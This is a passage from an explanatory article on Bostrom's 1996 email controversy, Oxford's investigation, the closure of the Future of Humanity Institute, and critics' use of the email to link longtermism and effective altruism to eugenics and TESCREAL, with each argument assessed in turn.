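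Later accounts support much of the complaint about management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The call for Bostrom to go had 97 points on the forum's later list, but he remained director.

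### Oxford's condemnation

Oxford University said that it and the Faculty of Philosophy were investigating the matter, and it condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. It added that neither the content nor the language was in line with its commitment to diversity and equality. The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, reported the statement, citing The Daily Beast.

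The faculty published its own paragraph on 13 January, which Cherwell quoted. It said that it was committed to academic freedom of speech and did not moderate its members' opinions, but that there was no room for hate speech. It then rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language" in which a member it did not name had first expressed them. CEA had not made clear which document it meant, but the faculty referred to both the email and the "recent apology". It did not explain which views in the apology it was rejecting. Bostrom had declined to take a position on genes and had called unequal access to education and healthcare unfair, and it is hard to believe that the faculty meant to reject the second view.

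The chair of the faculty board sent the same paragraph to all philosophy students and told them where they could find support. The faculty apparently also planned to invite them to a meeting on racial equity later in the term.

Some students wanted a stronger response. Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year philosophy, politics and economics student, told Cherwell that it "really stings" when staff who should support students view them "so deplorably". She said the email had tainted her time at Oxford and that she hoped the university would act. Deborah Ogunnoiki, the classics student who had told the paper that Bostrom's words terrified her, felt that the philosophy department was protecting him more than its Black students.

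### The investigation and its outcome

Ough reports that the university suspended Bostrom during the investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know how this affected them, but the university would not discuss the institute's affairs with them because these were a matter for Bostrom as director.

On 10 August 2023 Oxford gave Bostrom its conclusion, "we do not consider you to be a racist". It added that it did not think he held racist views and that it considered his apology sincere. He returned to work. The wording comes from an excerpt, containing an ellipsis, that Bostrom selected and added to the apology on his website. Oxford does not appear to have published the outcome or confirmed the text. Ough quotes part of it as the words of a university representative, but when he sent Oxford detailed questions, he received only its general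 statement about FHI's closure.

The outcome may be consistent with the January condemnation, because Oxford had condemned views that Bostrom expressed, mostly in 1996, and later reached a conclusion about what he believed in 2023. But the excerpt does not explain how the investigators reached that conclusion, what they counted as a racist view, or whether they asked him the question about genes that he had declined to answer in public.

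After the ellipsis, the university also praises Bostrom for acknowledging "the distress your actions caused" and for starting to reflect on and educate himself about what had happened. The January apology contains no such acknowledgement, which was one of the main complaints about it. He must have made the acknowledgement during the investigation, so Oxford based its judgement partly on something the public had not seen.

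### Why FHI closed

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, eight months after Oxford cleared the institute's director. Its troubles had begun years before the 2023 controversy over his email. In its closing statement, the institute described "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

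In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, Sandberg (2024) describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He recalls that getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails, even after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history, but much of the money went unspent because FHI could not hire. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

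Sandberg also admits that FHI had not invested enough in university politics and had several times offended other parts of the university by misjudging how they would take a message. He does not mention the email, either there or in his account of the final years. He was Bostrom's friend and had defended him in public, so his silence is only weak evidence that the email made no difference. Much stronger evidence is that the freeze began before Torres found the email in 2022.

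Ough's reporting, which draws on interviews with former staff, fits this account. FHI used Gmail when the university wanted Outlook, its researchers travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay for a visitor's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which annoyed the university. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

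The email may still have contributed to FHI's closure. For part of 2023 the institute had no director, when it badly needed one to negotiate with the university. Its senior staff considered trying to save it by hiring a chief executive, leaving Oxford or moving to the Faculty of Physics. Any of these plans would have been easier with goodwill, and a former member told Ough that the controversy had further damaged FHI's reputation. In the forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone who had advised on an earlier review of FHI's place in the university wrote that they "can't imagine it helped in winning allies", but recalled that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy.

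Oxford said publicly that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom told Ough more specifically that the university closed FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it. He said he had asked whether the email had influenced the decision, and that the university told him it had not. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted this. A university would have good reason not to admit closing an institute over an email after clearing the person who wrote it, so its denial does not prove much. But no document or witness so far shows that the email was the deciding factor, and the faculty had already been restricting FHI for more than two years when Bostrom published it.

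Bostrom told Ough that he was relieved by the closure, because he had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out". Soon afterwards, his website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The apology remains on the site, with only the excerpt from Oxford's outcome added.

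## How critics used the email against existential-risk research and effective altruism

In January 2023 Torres, a former longtermist, used Bostrom's email to introduce a Truthdig article arguing that longtermism is "eugenics on steroids" and that the prejudices of the old eugenics movement survive among people who study existential risk.

Torres had meant the email only as background and did not want the accusation to depend on it. They wrote that people make mistakes, that someone can say something racist without being a racist, and that a single statement should not define a career.

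### The argument

Torres treats the email as a record of what Bostrom believed in 1996. Bostrom did not withdraw the claim about intelligence in his apology, and in later work he returned to intelligence, heredity and birth rates. Torres therefore finds it "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that Bostrom still believes white people are more intelligent than Black people.

Torres then turns to the people around Bostrom, naming about ten well-known effective altruists, longtermists and writers they admire who, in Torres's view, hold racist or eugenic opinions or tolerate them in others. Torres also traces transhumanism back to the biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres concludes that longtermists would happily go beyond the old eugenicists' aim of improving the human stock and create a "posthuman" stock to succeed it.

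Torres charges that some of the movement's most influential members have expressed, promoted "or at least tolerated" these views, but adds that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds them. *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres's follow-up in Truthdig, again emphasizes how comfortable leading longtermists seem to be with such attitudes.

Torres describes Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, as believing that Black people are less intelligent than white people for genetic reasons, and mistakenly calls this "exactly the view that Bostrom expressed in his email". Bostrom made a claim about average IQ but gave no cause for it. Eugenics is about heredity, and someone who blames bad schools for a gap in test scores has no reason to care who has children. The email alone does not connect Bostrom to eugenics, so Torres has to rely on the later papers to make that connection.

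### "Dysgenic pressures"

The most important of these papers is *Existential Risks* (2002), which helped to found the field. In it, Bostrom catalogues the ways humanity could lose its future. He calls a sudden disaster that ends humanity a "bang". In a "crunch", people survive but civilization never recovers or never advances.

Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning selection against traits such as intelligence, as one possible cause of a crunch. He suggests that an advanced society may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people, and that "in some places" those who achieve more intellectually seem to have fewer children. If this continued long enough, he writes, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

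Torres quotes the prediction but leaves out the next three paragraphs, which all make it less worrying. Bostrom points out that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, although nobody had settled whether people had really become better at important kinds of thinking. He expects parents will soon be able to choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. He also thinks human evolution is so slow that other developments will make the issue "moot" before it has any significant effect.

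Bostrom considered crunches much less likely than bangs. He ranked the risks in each category roughly by probability and put dysgenic pressures third among the crunches, after resource depletion and a world government or other static society that stops progress. Vice mentioned that the trend might not hold and that genetic engineering might counteract it, but it left out Bostrom's strongest reason for not worrying, which is that evolution is slow.

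Some of Torres's criticism is fair even when the entry is read in full. Fear of dysgenic trends helped to justify forced sterilization, which California inflicted on some 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979. Bostrom lists such trends as a risk without mentioning that history. One of his reasons for not worrying is that parents will be able to select their children's genes, which many people would also call eugenics. But anyone who tries to list every existential risk has to include some implausible ones, and Bostrom spends most of this short entry explaining why the risk is unlikely to matter.

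Torres also reads "in some places" as a reference to race, because white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups, both in the United States and worldwide. Bostrom does not mention race, and the pattern he describes could also hold among people of the same race. This part of the argument is circular, because only a reader who already assumes that Bostrom kept his 1996 belief will find race in the sentence, and Torres offers the sentence as evidence that he kept it.

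### The footnote and the embryos

According to Torres, Bostrom repeated the claim in a 2017 book chapter with Sandberg, writing that "IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". That date makes the interest look more recent than it was. The chapter, in Ho's *Philosophical Issues in Pharmaceutics* (2017), is a version of *The wisdom of nature*, which Bostrom and Sandberg first published in 2009.

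The sentence comes from a footnote in *Wisdom of Nature*. Bostrom and Sandberg propose testing any enhancement of the human body by asking why evolution has not already made the change if it would be so good for us. One possible answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which is often different from what people value. The footnote gives the correlation between IQ and fertility as a possible example. They do not describe the correlation as a danger there or propose to do anything about it.

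Torres looked up the three papers Bostrom and Sandberg cited, all from the 1970s and 1980s. One compares the vocabulary scores of Black and white Americans and states that "nonwhites average more children and lower test scores". It is fair to ask whether they chose their sources carefully, but they cited the paper for the general correlation and did not repeat its claims about race.

Another passage in the chapter would have helped Torres more. Bostrom and Sandberg discuss the hypothesis that Ashkenazi Jews have high average IQ scores because certain genes that cause disease in people who inherit two copies improve cognition in people who inherit only one. They call the evidence circumstantial, but write that if researchers confirmed the advantage, genetic screening or intervention could be a workable way to enhance cognition.

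Bostrom had therefore taken a genetic explanation for a group difference seriously in print, years before he wrote in his apology that he had no particular interest in the question. These are compatible, since he raised the hypothesis briefly, in a chapter of about 40 pages, to illustrate a point about enhancement. Still, the passage is closer to the email's subject than anything Torres quotes from Bostrom's later work. Torres does not mention it, despite criticizing the psychologist Steven Pinker in the same article for accepting a similar hypothesis.

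Torres's last example is *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, which Bostrom published with Carl Shulman in 2014. Torres reports its most startling figure, a gain of up to 130 IQ points. This would require selecting the embryos with the best genetic markers, using stem cells to make new embryos from them, and repeating the process ten times. Bostrom and Shulman thought that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the next 50 years, and that very large changes would depend on making eggs and sperm from stem cells, if that became possible in humans. Their summary presents genetic enhancement as a complement to education and nutrition, and does not mention race.

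### What Bostrom wrote against racism

Torres acknowledges that Bostrom has condemned racism in print. *Transhumanist Values* (2003) calls racism "unacceptable", along with sexism and religious intolerance. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* lists it with murder, rape and genocide among the parts of human nature that we should not accept. Even the footnoted chapter in *Wisdom of Nature* includes "lack of racial prejudice" in a list of traits that may be good for society.

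These statements are weaker than they seem, because he defined racism so narrowly in his email that a person could condemn racism and still believe that one race is less intelligent than another.

The World Transhumanist Association's list of frequently asked questions, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemns the coercion in twentieth-century eugenics programmes and rejects the "racialist and classist assumptions" behind them. Those assumptions surely included the belief that some races are innately inferior. Bostrom was writing on behalf of a movement and did not refer to his email, but the list comes closer to rejecting that belief than anything in his apology. Torres quotes the line in Truthdig only to argue that transhumanists do not live up to it.

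### Other longtermists

Torres has stronger evidence about some of the other people than about Bostrom. In a leaked email, the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists revere, wrote that "human biodiversity" was "probably partially correct" and asked his correspondent never to tell anyone. "Human biodiversity" refers to the view that groups differ in traits like intelligence for genetic reasons.

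The podcaster Sam Harris said that it would be "a miracle" if genetically different populations all had the same mean IQ. He added that this was no argument for discrimination, a caveat that Torres reports in an endnote but does not accept as an excuse. Because Harris is mainly an ally of the movement, Torres relies on what its leaders did. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill all appeared on Harris's podcast after he made such remarks, and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* carried praise from him. Torres asked MacAskill about this in a public question session on Reddit, and reports that the question quickly disappeared. The podcast appearances suggest that the guests did not consider Harris's views on race a reason to stay away, which supports the charge of tolerance, but they do not show that the guests agreed with him.

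Other examples are weaker. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu cited *The Bell Curve* for its data linking IQ to poverty and crime, which a person can accept without sharing Murray's views on race. Yudkowsky once outlined a eugenics programme because somebody asked how he would design one, and Torres concedes that it was a fictional exercise. Peter Singer, a founding influence on effective altruism, co-wrote a book arguing that some severely disabled infants should be killed. Many people find this horrifying, but the argument concerns individual infants and is not a proposal to change a population's heredity.

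Torres writes that once you start looking for examples, "they begin to appear everywhere". But a search for offensive remarks will find some in almost any large group, and Torres does not compare longtermists with other philosophers or people in the technology industry. The examples are good evidence that a few prominent people hold or tolerate such views, but they don't show how common those views are.

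Torres quotes Zoe Cremer, a critic who knew effective altruism well. She observed that intelligence "plays a dominant role in EA", that surveys sometimes ask members for their IQ, and that members show humility by ranking themselves below their revered leaders. Her point was about status, but it helps to explain why the argument about the email was so painful. If a community treats clever people's time as more precious, its members may well hear a claim that their racial group is less intelligent as a claim that they matter less.

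### Where ideas come from

Torres sees a similarity between Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and Huxley's writing. Huxley wrote in 1950 that humanity would at last be "consciously fulfilling its real destiny", and Ord writes of fulfilling our long-term potential. Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, the next article in the series, goes back to Plato.

Huxley decided in the 1930s that eugenicists should reject racism, so the link to him does not explain any racism among longtermists. To explain that, Torres turns to the Extropians. Bostrom's email was not the only one of its kind in the movement. One list member wrote that he most desired "the separation of the white and black races", though others objected. In 1997 a group of Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent new students a pamphlet that claimed the university's average woman was less intelligent than its average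 man, and made the same claim about minority students.

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Torres had faced a similar issue earlier. *A Harmful Idea* answered a critic, Avital Balwit, and pointed out that she worked at FHI and was "defending her boss' views". Her job was a good reason to check her claims carefully, but refuting them still required disputing the claims themselves, which Torres went on to do one by one. Bostrom's email is similarly a reason to examine his later work closely, but it does not establish whether that work is sound.

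Another reply is that voluntary enhancement is very different from what states did in the name of eugenics. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined giving parents a choice about their children's genes, whereas the Nazis forcibly sterilized over 400,000 people. *Noticing the Skulls, Longtermism Edition*, a post on the EA Forum, dismisses the equation of transhumanism with eugenics as "farcical" but accepts that some longtermist proposals could make inequality worse.

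Torres argues that "liberal" and "authoritarian" eugenics would turn out much alike in practice. Torres predicts that longtermist policies would make societies more uniform and less free, deepen global inequality and entrench white supremacy, but leaves the argument for this to a later article. The worry about inequality is understandable, since rich parents could presumably buy enhancements first, but unequal access to a treatment is a different wrong from forcing it on people, and wider access would reduce it. Torres has a better counterexample in Savulescu, who once argued that "moral bioenhancement", or biological changes to make people behave better, should be mandatory.

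### What extinction has to do with it

Even if Torres were right about Bostrom, people would still have good reasons to prevent human extinction. It would kill everyone alive today. Longtermists also point to the number of people who could live in the future. About 117 billion people have lived so far, and Bostrom estimated that 10<sup>38</sup> people could live in each century if our descendants settled the surrounding galaxies and ran vast computer simulations. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about race or IQ, though many readers find it far-fetched. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay hostile to the movement, correctly lists AI and engineered pathogens as the existential risks that longtermists consider most probable. A pathogen would be just as dangerous whatever Bostrom believed as a student.

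Before the email surfaced, the EA Forum post *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* had already tried to separate the field from its founder. It accepted many criticisms of Bostrom but argued that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, avoid them.

Critics can answer that founders help decide what a field counts as a loss. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom lists "technological arrest" as a crunch. In this scenario, the transition to a posthuman world proves so difficult that we never make it. Many people would not consider it a disaster if humans stayed human. Bostrom concedes that identifying some of the paper's other risks requires knowing which futures are "desirable". Ord kept this part of the view, writing that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

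This is a serious objection to letting a small group define humanity's potential, and Torres points out that the movement's revered thinkers are all white men. It applies to existential risk in Bostrom's broad sense, but much less to extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. Critics have also made this objection without relying on the email.

### From the email to TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru used the argument in a dispute about AI. Gebru had written that white men designed IQ tests around their own idea of "smartness". In 2023, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely related: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence and transform the world, and cosmists want humans or their successors to spread through space. The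 rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky to improve people's reasoning.

Researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems had often complained that talk of extinction diverts attention from those harms. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) went further and argued that the movements behind such talk have common roots in eugenics. They also connected these movements to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at almost any intellectual task, and argued that the promise of a utopia through AGI puts marginalized people at risk.

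The TESCREAL acronym helps show that people on opposite sides of a debate about AI can share assumptions. People who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to stop it may both take for granted that it will shape the whole future. But the acronym is misleading when critics use it to attribute one group's beliefs to another, since someone can fear that AI will kill everyone without wanting to become posthuman. Torres has accepted part of this point, writing that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists.

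Biopolitical Times' *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* uses the email in a similar way. It presents Bostrom as the latest leading figure to bring scrutiny on effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, and links all three to eugenics. The lab-made gametes in the title are eggs and sperm made from stem cells, which Bostrom and Shulman had written about in 2014.

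Torres has since accused people who had no part in the 1996 thread of eugenics. In ZNetwork's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans, Literally*, Torres uses TESCREAL to explain why Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman embrace visions of a posthuman future. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of using concern about AI safety to hide a "radical transhumanist agenda", and recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. The failed prediction is a fair reason to distrust the dates Yudkowsky gives, but his hopes for a posthuman future are no reason to think that a superintelligent machine would be safe.
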